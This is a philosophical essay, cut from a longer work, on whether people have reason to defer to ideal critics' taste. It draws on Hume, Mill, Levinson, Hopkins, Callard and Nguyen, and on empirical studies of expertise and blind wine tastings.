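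The team's plans for a follow-up raise another worry. In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (2013), they explain that they considered using the painter Armen Eloyan as an example of bad art, but dropped him when they came to like his paintings, reasoning that they should have liked bad paintings less. If they exclude every "bad" picture that improves with viewing, they can't test whether bad art can improve with viewing.

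Familiarity also doesn't explain how a work became familiar in the first place. McGorrigan grants that admiration might spread without any justification, as ideas do, but says it is then unclear why people choose to spread admiration for some works and not others. Exposure may help keep *Lear* on every school syllabus once it is there, but it can't explain why anyone liked the play at its first performance.

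### Do works last because important people like them?

The people who decide which works to spread may do so for reasons that have little to do with how rewarding the works are. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in *Distinction* that taste expresses social class. As Kátai (2024) explains in *Can Critics Create a Standard of Taste?*, this argument rests on *cultural capital*, the knowledge, tastes and preferences that people acquire through their upbringing, and *habitus*, the habits and dispositions that result. Together they mark a person's place in society. Dominant groups can then impose their preferences on everyone else and present them as the standard of taste.

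On this explanation, *King Lear* lasts because knowing it marks a person as educated. Parents who want their children to succeed make sure they learn it, and those children do the same for their own children. Hume's traits also look less neutral, because practice and comparison take leisure and often money. Ideal critics would then resemble izeal critics more than Levinson allows, except that their shared background happens to carry prestige.

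Zahrádka (2014), in *Does "Great" Art Exist?*, examines a related claim by the literary theorist Barbara Herrnstein Smith. She argued that the texts that survive tend to be the ones that appear to support the established order, since people with cultural power usually belong to the established classes or serve them. Zahrádka thinks she exaggerates. Manet's *Olympia* and Nabokov's *Lolita* both entered the canon after offending respectable opinion.

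He also cites Willie van Peer's comparison of *Romeo and Juliet* with its main source, a 1562 poem by Arthur Brooke. The poem tells nearly the same story, but it is full of moralizing and urges people to obey the social order, while Shakespeare's play sides with the lovers. If survival depended on supporting the establishment, Brooke's poem should have outlasted the play. Van Peer attributes its failure to inferior writing.

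One pair of works can't support a general conclusion, but it counts against the idea that a text's survival depends on its message. It hardly counts against Bourdieu, because a work doesn't have to flatter the upper classes to serve them as a mark of distinction. A difficult or shocking work may serve that purpose better than a pious one.

Zahrádka's own objection is that Levinson's argument leads to an infinite regress. A work enters the canon because critics recommend it. Levinson says those critics have authority because they were able to recognize earlier masterworks. But those works had their status because still earlier critics recommended them, and so on, so no one ever establishes that the works were good.

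This would be a serious problem if critics alone decided what lasts, but Levinson's test also counts wide appeal within a culture. Londoners paid a penny to stand through Shakespeare's plays without waiting for critics to recommend them. Later admirers don't have to rely on the judgment of earlier ones either, since they can read the plays themselves and stop if they are bored.

Still, Zahrádka's objection points to a weakness in Levinson's evidence. Ten witnesses who have discussed a robbery with each other provide weaker evidence than ten who have never met. Similarly, if each generation learns what to admire from the one before, four centuries of admiration for *Lear* are much weaker evidence than four centuries of independent opinions would be. Even *Ran* isn't fully independent, since Shakespeare had been a prestigious import in Japan for about a century when Kurosawa made it.

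The best evidence for Levinson would therefore come from admirers who have little contact with each other and nothing to gain socially from admiring the work. Homer's survival through changes of religion and government is some evidence of this kind, although new elites often take over the status symbols of old ones. Social status probably explains much of what people *say* they admire, but it is a less convincing explanation of why people reread a book in private for forty years. Kátai, drawing on the philosopher Alexander Nehamas, adds that people can move between communities of taste and come to love things their upbringing never prepared them for.

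Familiarity and status probably explain part of why some works last, and in particular cases they may explain most of it. There is still reason to think that a work admired by very different audiences has an unusual power to reward people, but we can't safely infer from its survival how much better it is than a less famous work.

### Works that did not last

It would be even less safe to infer that a forgotten work is bad. Robson treats the test of time as evidence only about works that pass it. Fire or neglect destroyed some works before they could be tested. Others failed the test because critics systematically undervalued artists of a certain sex, race or class.

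Zahrádka puts more weight on works that were never made. Before 1800, with few exceptions, women had no institutional access to literary education and could not publish in the established genres. He thinks this explains their near absence from the literary canon better than prejudice among the people who later selected it. He thinks prejudice also caused some good work to be overlooked, such as that of the Czech artist Běla Kolářová, which New York's Museum of Modern Art bought only recently.

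Whether a work lasts sometimes depends on where it hangs. In Cutting's study, pictures in private collections appeared in far fewer books than pictures in museums, and when he paired the two, viewers chose the museum picture 61 percent of the time. Caillebotte's own paintings were little known for decades. According to caa.reviews, organizers of earlier exhibitions attached the word "Impressionism" to his name partly to bring him into the canon.

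Works that have stood the test of time can also lose their standing in a later era, as Babette Babich's collection *Reading David Hume's "Of the Standard of Taste"* points out. So whether a work passes the test depends partly on when we judge it.

These gaps affect critics as well as works, because Levinson identifies ideal critics by their ability to appreciate masterworks. Suppose the surviving masterworks are mostly tragedies, epics and oil paintings by men who had access to patrons and publishers. People who fully appreciate those works may still miss what is good about a piece of embroidery or a punk record. Oscar could then be an excellent guide to a new tragedy but a poor guide to Radiohead. If Oscar is indifferent to one of Oliver's favorites, Oliver shouldn't conclude that it has little to offer unless Oscar's training prepared him to judge that kind of work.

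### From people in general to Oliver

Even if *King Lear* does have an unusual power to reward human beings, it doesn't follow that it will reward any particular person. When the American radio host Ira Glass announced that Shakespeare "sucks," The New Republic's *Ira Glass Says Shakespeare Sucks. He's Wrong* replied that if *Lear* leaves a spectator unmoved, something is wrong with the spectator, not the play. Levinson's argument gives this view some support. But even if the view is correct, Glass could reasonably ask how long it would take him to learn to appreciate the play and what he would gain by it.

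The record of admiration for the play mostly preserves the opinions of people who stayed to the end and liked it, with few traces of those who went home at the interval. Four centuries of praise show that the play has rewarded a great many people, but not what fraction of those who tried it came to love it, or how much effort that took.

The same work can reward a reader at one time and not at another. Smith, quoted by Zahrádka, reported that almost every one of Shakespeare's sonnets had at some time given her literary experience of the most intense kind she was capable of, and that every one had at some other time seemed clumsy, silly or bland. She thought this depended on her needs, interests and expectations at the moment. So a critic may know what the sonnets can offer people without knowing what they would offer Oliver this winter.

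How much this uncertainty matters depends on how much time and effort a work takes. *Ran* takes less than three hours, so a moderate chance of a memorable evening is reason enough to choose it over a film nobody has recommended. Spending a year learning to love Mozart is a bigger risk, and for that Oliver needs evidence about himself. His love of Proust is some evidence, since it shows that at least one long and demanding masterwork was worth the effort for him. But he has also heard Mozart and is still lukewarm, and he can't tell from two centuries of other people's delight whether another year of listening would change that.

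## Why believe critics about an experience one has not had?

Oliver knows what he gets from Radiohead, but he has only Oscar's word for what he would get from Mozart if he learned to hear the music as Oscar does. To choose well between Radiohead and Mozart, he would have to compare two experiences, and he has had only one. Oscar may have had both, and the Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that someone who has had both is the right person to ask.

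### Judges who know both pleasures

In *Utilitarianism*, Mill defended the view that happiness consists of pleasure. Critics complained that this view was fit only for animals. Mill replied that some kinds of pleasure are better than others, so he needed a way to tell which ones. *Higher and Lower Pleasures* (Gibbs 1986) explains that Mill thought only experienced and competent judges could do this. He held that one pleasure is better than another if all or almost all the people "competently acquainted" with both decidedly prefer it.

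Mill's test adds a comparison to the masterworks argument. Two centuries of admiration show that Mozart rewards people, but most of his admirers never compared him with anything like Radiohead, whereas Mill's judges have. The test also excludes izeal critics, since being shy and left-handed doesn't acquaint anyone with more pleasures.

But Mill required his judges to be equally capable of enjoying both pleasures, and training can make a judge less able to enjoy one of them. In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, C. Thi Nguyen recalls living happily on TV dinners and fast food until he took a trip with a friend who knew more about food. When he returned to his small town, the burgers and fish sticks had lost their appeal, and he had to travel a long way to find a satisfying meal. He would presumably choose the subtler cooking over the fish sticks today, but he can no longer enjoy fish sticks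 as he once did, so he would be comparing a pleasure he still has with one he only remembers.

Oscar has the same difficulty if he doesn't enjoy Radiohead. By Mill's conditions, he is then no better placed than Oliver to compare the band with Mozart, because each of them can enjoy only one of the two. He might qualify if he once loved Radiohead and remembers the experience accurately, though people often judge their old enthusiasms unfairly. Plenty of people have learned to love Mozart and still enjoy Radiohead, and Oliver would do better to ask them.

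A second problem is that the judges are a selected group. Suppose a hundred people who love musicals sign up for a two-year course in opera. Seventy drop out, and of the thirty who finish, twenty-seven say they now prefer opera. The seventy don't count as judges because they never became competently acquainted with opera, so the majority for opera is 90 percent. But only twenty-seven of the original hundred came to prefer it. A newcomer's chances of doing so are probably worse than 90 percent, though they may be better than 27 percent, because some of the others probably left for reasons like moving house or having a baby and might have come to love opera had they stayed.

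Mill could reply that he was asking which pleasure is better, not how likely anyone is to acquire it. Even so, the thirty who stayed may have had temperaments that opera suits unusually well. In that case, their preference shows which pleasure is better for people like them, but not what the other seventy would have preferred if they had finished. The thirty have also spent two years on opera, which gives them a motive to believe the time was worthwhile.

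If Mill's test worked, it would give anyone who can enjoy only the worse of two pleasures a reason to *learn to like* the better one, which the judges prefer. It would give them less reason to choose now what the judges would choose, because a person who can't yet enjoy opera won't get the better pleasure by going to one.

### Why people give up the higher pleasures

Some people who know both kinds of pleasure choose the kind Mill thought lower. One of his two explanations is weakness of will. People ruin their health for bodily pleasures while knowing that health is the greater good, so choosing a pleasure doesn't always mean judging it better.

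Mill's other explanation concerns people who are enthusiastic about noble things when young and become lazy and selfish as they get older. He thought they had already lost the ability to enjoy the higher pleasures, and so did not voluntarily choose the lower ones over them. The capacity for nobler feelings is in most people "a very tender plant, easily killed," Mill writes, and it can die simply from lack of nourishment. In most young people it dies quickly if their work and company give them no chance to use it.

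This is plausible about many people who have stopped reading. Someone who read poetry at twenty and now works sixty hours a week may not enjoy a sonnet at eleven at night. If she watches television instead, that is poor evidence that television is better. Oliver's lukewarm response to Mozart might have a similar cause if he has only ever listened while answering email.

But disuse could explain the critics' preference equally well. If it can destroy a taste for poetry, it can also destroy a taste for fish sticks or pop songs, and then critics who prefer poetry have lost a capacity too. Mill would need a reason to think that only the higher capacities are fragile, and Nguyen's trip suggests that the lower ones are fragile too.

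It also becomes hard to say what would count against Mill. If we take preferring the lower pleasure as proof that a person has lost the capacity for the higher one, no competent judge can prefer the lower. We would need independent evidence of the loss. For example, the lapsed reader could spend a month with her old books. If she still loved them but went back to television without regret, Mill would have to count her as a competent judge who disagrees with him or attribute her choice to weakness.

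### Could Oliver consult his own ideal self?

Perhaps Oliver shouldn't rely on Oscar at all. Sobel's defense of idealization, which concerned a better-informed version of the same person, suggests asking how Oliver would respond if he had Hume's five traits. This ideal Oliver would share the actual Oliver's temperament and past, so his favorites would be better evidence than Oscar's of what Oliver could come to love.

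The philosopher Matthew Kieran argues in *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal* (2008) that we are unlikely ever to know reliably how such a counterpart would respond to a given work. One reason is that becoming an ideal critic would reshape a person's aesthetic character as well as refine it. Another is that people bring their characters and life histories to the art they appreciate. Suppose Oliver loves Proust partly because he first read him while his grandmother was dying. Oliver can't learn by introspection, or from Oscar, whether years of practice and comparison would preserve that association or wear it away.

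We could credit ideal Oliver with superhuman abilities, such as being able to set aside any association and respond to each work in whatever way suits it. Kieran thinks this only partly solves the problem and undermines a central part of the reason for appealing to ideal critics. Philosophers presumably found ideal critics appealing because such critics were recognizably like us, only better placed to judge. A being who could take on any character would be a strange guide to what suits Oliver's character.

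Van der Berg reports that Kieran extends the point to people who are quite close to being true judges, since even they could not know what the true judges would recommend. He then offers defenders of ideal critics a reply. On the constituting view, ideal critics only have to fix which works are good, while real, fallible critics can guide people.

The reply protects the theory of value, but it makes Levinson's question harder to answer. Physicists define the second by the behavior of cesium atoms. A kitchen timer contains no cesium, but it is still useful because a chain of comparisons connects it to that definition. If people who are nearly ideal critics can't tell what ideal critics would recommend, no such chain connects a newspaper reviewer to the ideal, and Oliver has no reason to treat the reviewer's opinion as an approximation of an ideal critic's.

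Kieran's argument is most convincing about particular works and close comparisons. Oliver can be fairly sure that his ideal counterpart would rank Milton above Ogilby, but much less sure whether he would love *Don Giovanni* or merely admire it. So the argument most weakens the case for *choosing* works and *learning to like* them on the ideal self's advice, since both usually depend on particular predictions. It also weakens the case for *belief* if value depends on how ideal critics would respond.

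### Believing before seeing

Many philosophers think that Oliver shouldn't even believe that *Don Giovanni* is good until he has heard it. They often appeal to what Richard Wollheim named the *acquaintance principle*. Robert Hopkins (2011) discusses a version of it in *How to be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony*, according to which nobody has the right to an aesthetic belief about an object they haven't experienced themselves. On this version, a person who has never seen a pot has no right to believe it is beautiful, however trustworthy the friend who praised it.

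The principle concerns *pure* testimony, in which one person believes something just because another person has said it. Much criticism isn't pure testimony. When Oscar points out that a melody in the first act returns in the last, he gives Oliver something to listen for.

Hopkins mainly asks what could be wrong with pure testimony about art. One possibility, which he calls "unavailability," is that it can't transmit knowledge. One explanation is that there is no aesthetic knowledge to transmit, but then it is unclear why anyone should bother to see the pot. Another is that critics disagree too much for anyone to know which of them to trust. But widespread disagreement should also make people doubt their own judgment, which pessimists about testimony usually tell us to rely on.

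Track records are a further problem for this view. Suppose Oliver's friend has praised fifty films, and he has watched them all and found forty-eight excellent. When she praises another, he has the kind of evidence he would accept on any other subject. If anyone can know that a film is excellent, he can surely know it this way.

Hopkins therefore prefers "unusability." On this view, the friend's word may well offer Oliver knowledge, but a further norm makes it wrong for him to use it. People don't normally turn knowledge down, but Hopkins finds that experts sometimes do. A historian may think that a colleague is the better scholar and *knows* why a war began, but she still works through the evidence before adopting his conclusion, because settling such questions for herself is part of her job. A norm of this kind can only give people a reason to withhold belief, never a reason to believe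 something that their evidence doesn't support.

The acquaintance principle is one candidate for the norm. Another is that people must grasp what makes an aesthetic belief true, such as the shape and coloring that make a pot beautiful. If a general rule, like one of Hume's rules of art, correctly stated which shapes make pots beautiful, a person could apply it to a pot she had only read about and understand why that pot is beautiful. She would satisfy the second norm but still violate the acquaintance principle. Hopkins doesn't commit to either norm.

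Any pessimist has to explain why it is fine to see a film because a friend recommended it. Choosing that film over the others seems rational only if one believes that it is better, and that belief comes from testimony. Hopkins replies that the norm against forming such beliefs from testimony lapses when nobody could follow it. Oliver, for example, wants to see one film this evening. He can't judge all the films without seeing them, and if he formed no opinion about any of them, he would have to choose at random or stay at home. So he may take his friend's word until he has seen the film.

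Hopkins thinks a friend's opinion of a film should count for nothing once you have seen it yourself. Suppose Oliver comes out of the cinema unsure whether the film was any good. It seems wrong for him to settle the matter by recalling that his friend liked it. Someone who sees nothing wrong with aesthetic testimony has to explain why her word, if it was good evidence before he saw the film, isn't still good evidence afterwards. Hopkins admits that a determined opponent could simply insist that it is.

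This kind of pessimism restricts only what Oliver may believe on Oscar's say-so, so Oliver may still choose a concert on Oscar's recommendation. He may also try to learn to like Mozart, since that requires listening to Mozart. Hopkins expects his account of lapsing norms to cover aesthetic education too.

### What people know about Beethoven

Robson points out that pessimists about testimony can't consistently trust the test of time. Our evidence that readers in 1750 admired Homer is mainly what they wrote, so anyone who concludes from their admiration that Homer is great is relying on testimony.

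A pessimist might try to keep the test of time by considering only whether works continue to hold people's attention, not what people say about them. The philosopher Anthony Savile proposed a careful test of roughly this kind. Robson's counterexample is the Victorian poet William McGonagall, whose lines on the Tay Bridge disaster have stayed in print for more than a century because they are so bad. Survival alone doesn't distinguish his poems from Dante's, so we also need to know whether readers praised them or laughed at them.

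Pessimism and the test of time can't both be right, and Robson gives up pessimism. He asks us to imagine someone who has never heard Beethoven's music but knows his reputation. It would be strange to say that she knows nothing about how good the music is. Hopkins could reply that she has this knowledge but may not use it. His account of when that norm lapses would then awkwardly imply that she may believe Beethoven was a great composer once she is choosing between concerts, but not while she has no plans to hear him, because then she can easily form no opinion.

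Robson also argues that first-hand judgments of art are less reliable than they seem. In a 1983 study, right-handed people tended to prefer paintings with the main interest on the right, and left-handed people tended to prefer it on the left. In two 2009 studies by Ayumi Yamada, people who had to explain what they *liked* about a representational painting and an abstract one tended to favor the representational one, while people who had to explain what they *disliked* were more likely to dislike it. At the Queen Elisabeth music competition, the order of the performers affected even expert judges' decisions, although it was set by chance.

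Such influences should mostly cancel out over centuries, because critics in different periods encounter a work in very different circumstances. Robson concludes that a long consensus is typically more secure than one's own impression or the word of a single critic. He grants that critics influence one another, but he thinks they disagree, and later generations overturn reputations, often enough to show a good deal of independence.

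This is a good case for *believing* that Mozart was a great composer before one can hear why. Levinson needs such beliefs to be legitimate, since his argument about masterworks starts from reports of what other people have admired. But the case doesn't extend to new works, where Oliver mostly wants Oscar's help. Robson still thinks that one critic's word can provide knowledge, depending on the critic's honesty and ability, which a track record like the friend's fifty films would help to establish.

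Robson accepts that nobody can *appreciate* a work through testimony. A person may know from generations of critics that the language of Shakespeare's sonnets is beautiful without having felt its beauty.

### Acting on a reason one can't see yet

Agnes Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, similarly distinguishes believing that something is valuable from valuing it. If her mother traveled to Bayreuth at great expense to hear Wagner, the trip would make sense because her mother values opera. Callard only believes that opera is valuable, so her friends would be baffled if she made the same trip. To value opera, she would also need to respond to it emotionally, see it as a reason to act, and regard those responses as justified.

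Testimony could therefore convince Oliver that Mozart is great without giving him a good reason to spend a year on Mozart. He wouldn't need the year if he already valued the music, and it is hard to see what purpose it would serve if he doesn't.

In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard (2016) proposes that people in this position can have *proleptic* reasons, which a person acts on while knowing that she doesn't yet fully grasp them. The Philosophers' Magazine's review of her book *Aspiration* describes her example of a person who takes music appreciation classes and works to stay awake and attentive at symphonies. She doesn't enjoy them, but she is trying to become someone who does. She knows that anything she says about the value of music to explain why she goes will be vague or slightly wrong. Callard thinks she is still being rational. As Thomason explains in a review of *Aspiration*, a person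 can act rationally even when her idea of the good she is pursuing is "not quite on target."

Callard calls this process *aspiration* and distinguishes it from *self-cultivation*, in which people change themselves to serve values they already have. Her giving up vegetarianism was self-cultivation, because she already cared about being a good guest and her relatives in Hungary kept serving her meat. By contrast, when she decided to study classics at Berkeley, she couldn't have said exactly what she hoped to get from it. She was trying to come to like it, not sampling it like a flavor of ice cream. She translated thousands of pages, wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus, and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. Although she describes her career as a classicist as "brief and doomed," she began to see the value of the work as she did it.

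Callard argues that proleptic reasons can't be worked out from a person's present desires. She therefore disagrees with philosophers who think all reasons for action must be worked out from present desires. Her view also removes one objection to learning from Oscar. If Oliver sets out to love Mozart, he isn't irrational just because doing so isn't the best way to get something he now wants.

However, Callard's account suits people who already feel that something is missing. Her music student knows that her own appreciation is defective and feels a need to improve it. Oliver has no such feeling about Mozart. He is content, and Levinson asks why he shouldn't remain so. Callard also says she is simply assuming that the changes she discusses are for the better, which is what Oliver would like someone to show him. A person could work just as hard to acquire the taste of izeal critics, with the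 same half-formed idea of what she would gain.

Aspiration can still help justify *learning to like* what critics like, provided that one has some other reason for choosing what to aspire to. The long consensus about Mozart could give Oliver such a reason, because it would give him some reason to believe that there is something in the music to hear. Callard explains how he could sensibly pursue that before he hears it.

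### Finding a critic who suits you

The philosopher Stephanie Ross makes a more practical proposal in her book *Two Thumbs Up*. According to PopMatters' *What Has a Real Critic Got to Offer?* (2020), Ross takes Hume's critics to be real people and adds imaginative fluency and emotional responsiveness to the five traits Hume lists. She expects these critics to disagree and to form clusters that share an outlook. She proposes that critics should assess only the types of work that can interest them. Likewise, readers should look for critics who suit them.

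Oliver could put this into practice by looking up what several critics wrote about twenty albums and novels he knows well. If one critic shares his love of Proust and Radiohead and his dislike of Celine Dion, her enthusiasm for a particular Mozart opera is much better evidence that he would like it than Oscar's would be. He doesn't need to know how his ideal self would respond, so Kieran's argument doesn't apply. Oliver would also learn more from the people who finished the opera course if he listened to those who started with tastes like his.

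The PopMatters reviewer agrees that readers already choose critics in this way, but has two complaints. The first is that restricting critics to art that can interest them won't end their disagreements, because nearly all critics already write only about such art and still disagree. The second is that Ross neglects money. *Rolling Stone* and a homemade six-page music magazine may each be a cluster, but a publicist with only three advance copies of an album will favor *Rolling Stone*, and readers can choose only among the critics who reach them.

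A close match also has a drawback, since a critic who agrees with Oliver about everything will rarely lead him to anything new. He would learn more from a critic who shares most of his favorites but also loves some things he has never managed to enjoy.

Ross's advice works best for choosing what to read or hear, but it may also support following critics who are not ideal. A friend with Oliver's exact tastes and very little delicacy might be a better guide for him than Oscar. If Oliver shared the izeal critics' traits of being shy, left-handed and raised by the sea, they might serve him well too. Hume's traits still help a reader choose among several people with similar tastes, because the one who has read more and notices more will know about more books and describe them more accurately. But then much of the reason to listen to that person is the similarity in taste, and Levinson wanted a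 reason to listen to ideal critics because they are *ideal*.

### Working it out for oneself

Nguyen thinks that deferring to a critic's judgment usually defeats the purpose of looking at art, even when the critic is right. He compares appreciation to a game. Marathon runners try to reach the finish line, but they don't take a taxi, because the finish line is there to give them something to run toward. Similarly, people who look at a painting try to judge it correctly for the sake of the looking, comparing and interpreting involved. Someone who adopts an expert's verdict skips that activity, as a runner who took a taxi would skip the running.

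Nguyen asks for more than the acquaintance principle does. He imagines a museum visitor, Brandon, who always rents the audio tour. Brandon looks at every painting and detail the recording mentions and at nothing else. He accepts its verdict only once he can see the relevant qualities for himself, and he never forms an opinion without such guidance. His judgments rest on first-hand experience and are mostly correct, but Nguyen thinks he is missing a large part of aesthetic life because he never decides where to look. Kate, by contrast, thinks hard about every film she sees, but sometimes calls a film boring without having seen it. Nguyen would reject that claim and still think her aesthetic life was going well.

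His account suggests where a norm against using testimony could get its authority, a question Hopkins left open. In *Art as a Shelter from Science* (2023), Nguyen describes avoiding testimony as a social norm that people have adopted, much as players accept the restrictions of a game. Rock climbers don't pull themselves up by the rope, because then they could make the same movements on every cliff and would never have to study the rock. In science, where people mostly want the right answer, they happily defer.

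The account also explains why a critic's disagreement can be valuable even if nobody should simply adopt the critic's view. Suppose Nguyen finds an album by the rap group Migos dull, and a musical friend tells him that he has missed its groove. This gives him a reason to listen again, which is the activity he values. By contrast, if he checked that 83 percent of critics liked a film just to win an argument about it, he would stop engaging with the film.

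So Nguyen would have Oliver defer to experts about what to choose, since they know which works will reward long attention, but not about what to believe once he is listening. Nguyen allows that beginners can use audio tours and critics' essays as a starting point, so his view is compatible with learning to like things with a critic's help.

Riggle, in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Valuing*, says that on Nguyen's view aesthetic valuing has an "inverted structure," because we seek good beliefs for the sake of what happens while we seek them. One difficulty is that people want other things from art besides the exercise of judgment. The view fits an argument over a film better than it fits someone who puts on a requiem after a funeral and may have no interest in assessing it.

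On Nguyen's view, having correct judgments isn't the point, so ideal critics are worth following less because they judge correctly than because they can direct people to absorbing works and point out things in them. A critic who was often wrong but always sent readers back to the book might do this better than Oscar. If careful judging is worth doing even when the verdict is negative, as Nguyen holds, the trip with the friend improved Oscar's life in one important way, even though he enjoyed fewer meals afterward. But Nguyen concedes that a life spent judging boring things would lack much of what makes art valuable, and the small town had little to offer besides burgers and fish sticks.

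## Do ideal critics enjoy more, and would that be a reason to follow them?

A better ear might leave Oliver with fewer records he wants to play, just as Nguyen's better palate left him with fewer places he wanted to eat. In *Of the Delicacy of Taste and Passion* (1741), Hume accepts that refinement has such costs but concludes that it still makes people happier. Oliver already wants to enjoy himself, so if Hume is right, he has a simple reason to follow Oscar.

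### Hume on taste and happiness

Hume compares two kinds of sensitivity. People with *delicacy of passion* feel good and bad luck intensely, so a favor wins their friendship at once and a small slight makes them furious. Hume thinks nobody would choose this temperament, because people have little control over their luck and great pains are far more common than great pleasures. *Delicacy of taste* is a similar sensitivity to poems, pictures and conversation. People with it relish the masterly touches in a poem and are just as keenly disgusted by the careless ones. Hume writes that, like delicacy of passion, it "enlarges the sphere both of our happiness and misery."

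Hume favors having a delicate taste, even though it brings larger pains as well as larger pleasures, because people have much more control over their books, amusements and company than over their luck. Someone with a delicate taste can look for good poems and put down bad ones, and so have the larger pleasures while avoiding most of the larger pains. Poems are also cheap, and Hume says that such a person enjoys a poem more than the most expensive luxury.

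This argument suits a private reader with a good library. A newspaper reviewer, the kind of critic Oliver would follow, has to finish whatever her editor sends, so she gets the pains of bad books as well. People also hear a lot of music they didn't choose, at weddings or from neighbours, and someone with an ordinary ear often quite likes it. And even a reader with delicate taste can't reliably choose good books, because she can't tell which ones are good before reading them.

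Hume thinks cultivating taste has other benefits. He first claims that it cures delicacy of passion, then decides he has gone too far and says instead that it strengthens the gentler emotions and weakens the rougher ones. He adds that it makes people fussier about company. A person who knows books and people well "has little enjoyment but in the company of a few select companions," and Hume counts this as an advantage because affection for a few people goes deeper.

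Someone who already enjoys most people's company might not see the advantage of the narrower circle that Hume welcomes. The philosopher Anthony Cross argues that many of the richest goods in aesthetic life are shared, such as belonging to an aesthetic community or tradition, and that the ideals of aesthetic hedonism are incompatible with a full commitment to these goods. If so, the narrower circle may be a loss, and we could miss it if we only add up one person's pleasures.

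### What two years of training might cost

Suppose Nora reads 20 popular novels a year and gets 8 units of pleasure from each, or 160 units a year. She decides to learn to like the serious novels that ideal critics prefer. For two years she reads 20 of those a year instead, but gets only 5 units from each, or 100 units a year, because she doesn't yet know how to read them. Over those two years, she gets 120 fewer units of pleasure than if she had kept reading popular novels.

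After the training, she gets 9 units from each serious novel, or 180 a year. She is 20 units a year better off, so she needs six more years to make up the 120 units she lost. She comes out ahead only in the ninth year after starting.

The units are imaginary, but they help show how easily the answer changes. Serious novels are often longer than popular ones, so we can assume that Nora reads slightly fewer novels after her training and that everything else stays the same.

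| Serious novels a year after training | Pleasure a year | Change from 160 | Years to recover 120 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | +20 | 6 |
| 19 | 171 | +11 | about 11 |
| 18 | 162 | +2 | 60 |
| 17 | 153 | −7 | never |

If Nora reads two fewer novels a year, she needs sixty years instead of six to recover the enjoyment she lost during the training, even though she still enjoys each novel more than she used to. The result changes this much because it depends on a small difference between two large totals. If she got 7 units from each novel during the training, she would lose only 40 units and recover them in two years, so she should care a lot about finding a good teacher. A reader of 25 also has more time to recover the loss than a reader of 85.

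Anyone who recommends Oscar's taste because it brings more pleasure has to make roughly this calculation, and whether it favors adopting his taste depends on the person. Mill would object to calculating this way, because he thought a pleasure of a better kind could be worth more than any quantity of a worse one.

It also supports some kinds of deference but not others. The calculation depends on Nora learning to like serious novels. If she let critics choose her novels but never came to share their taste, she would still get 5 units from each and would lose 60 units every year.

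### Does expertise raise enjoyment?

Van der Berg explains that, on the reading of Hume that Levinson and Mothersill made popular, true judges have sensibilities perfectly calibrated to get the most aesthetic pleasure. By definition, ideal critics in this sense enjoy more than Nora does. But if ideal critics are defined this way, she can't assume that a person with Hume's five traits is one. Someone would have to find out whether practice, comparison and the other traits raise enjoyment, and some of the evidence suggests that they lower it.

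In *Emotionally Numb*, Rocklage, Rucker and colleagues (2021) found that as people gained expertise in something they enjoyed, they tended to respond to it with less intense emotion. The study used more than 6 million observations of over 700,000 consumers, and the pattern held for films, photography, wine and beer.

Some of the data came from comparing certified experts with other people at a single point in time. This can't show that expertise dulls feeling, since people who feel less strongly may be more likely to become experts. The researchers therefore also followed consumers over time and saw their emotions fade as their expertise grew. But repetition could also explain this, because a thousandth beer may be less exciting than the first whether or not the drinker has learned anything.

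In experiments, novices became more emotionally numb when the researchers got them to use the kind of mental framework that experts apply. Experts recovered their feelings when asked to focus on emotion rather than expertise, according to Kellogg Insight, which reports research from Northwestern University's business school. Loran Nordgren, one of the researchers, speaks there of "the joys of being a novice."

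Rocklage and his colleagues found that people's feelings become weaker as they gain expertise. Hume would not have predicted this, because he thought that a delicate taste strengthens both the pleasures and the pains of art. But they studied expertise, which is closer to what Hume calls practice and comparison than to delicacy. Someone can have a lot of practice tasting beer and still be unable to detect a flavour as faint as that of the key in Hume's story of the wine cask.

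Weaker emotion is also not quite the same as less enjoyment. A person absorbed in a string quartet may be calm and still enjoy it very much, and Hume praised the "agreeable melancholy" that the arts produce. Also, with 6 million observations, even a tiny decline would be easy to detect, so the size of the study doesn't show how much feeling an expert loses.

Experts may also feel more than they express. Rucker told Fortune (2021), in a conversation about business leaders, that people who rely too much on such frameworks may come to express themselves less passionately. Rocklage has separately found, according to Northeastern University, where he now teaches, that new wine reviewers write confidently about what they taste, become more hesitant as they learn, and then regain their confidence. A hesitant review could easily sound less enthusiastic than its author was.

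The experiments are probably the most useful part for Nora, because they suggest that training need not permanently change how she responds to novels. If experts can put the framework aside and feel as they used to, she could analyze one novel and simply enjoy the next. Nguyen's experience with fish sticks suggests that this doesn't always work.

### Blind tastings

*Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (2008) measured more directly how much people liked what they tasted. Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues analyzed 6,175 ratings from 17 blind tastings in the United States, where 506 volunteers tried 523 wines costing from $1.65 to $150 a bottle. Neither the tasters nor the people pouring knew anything about a wine except its color. Tasters rated each wine bad, okay, good or great before discussing it with anyone, and the researchers scored these ratings from 1 to 4. About 12 percent of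 the tasters had some training, such as a sommelier course.

The untrained tasters liked expensive wines slightly less. If one wine costs ten times as much as another, the researchers' model predicts that untrained tasters would rate it about four points lower on a 100-point scale, and that trained tasters would rate it about seven points higher. The evidence that trained tasters prefer expensive wine is weak, however, and the researchers leave open whether the preference is real.

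The model also predicts that trained tasters will rate wines under $25.70 lower than untrained tasters do, and wines above that price higher. For a $10 bottle, it predicts a score of about 2.23 from an untrained taster and 2.10 from a trained one. The trained taster would have to spend about $42 to reach 2.23, and even a $100 bottle would score only about 2.30. So if the scores measure enjoyment, a wine course makes ordinary wine less enjoyable and slightly raises the most enjoyment a person can get from wine, but only for people who can afford expensive bottles.

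The figures for expensive wine are uncertain because very few of the ratings concern bottles near $42. When the researchers left out the cheapest and most expensive tenths of the sample, the remaining wines cost between $6 and $15, and the difference between the two groups was larger. Price and training together explained only about half of one percent of the variation in scores, so knowing that someone took a sommelier course is almost no help in predicting how much she will like a wine.

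It is also unclear whether the scores measure enjoyment. The question was "Overall, how do you find the wine?" and a sommelier might hear it as a request for a grade. A person can enjoy something a lot and still grade it low. Cyrus Khor, who writes about how judging and liking can differ, quotes the film critic Roger Ebert on *The Mummy*, which Ebert enjoyed but could hardly defend. If trained tasters were grading the wine's quality rather than reporting their enjoyment, their low marks for cheap wine don't show that they enjoyed it less.

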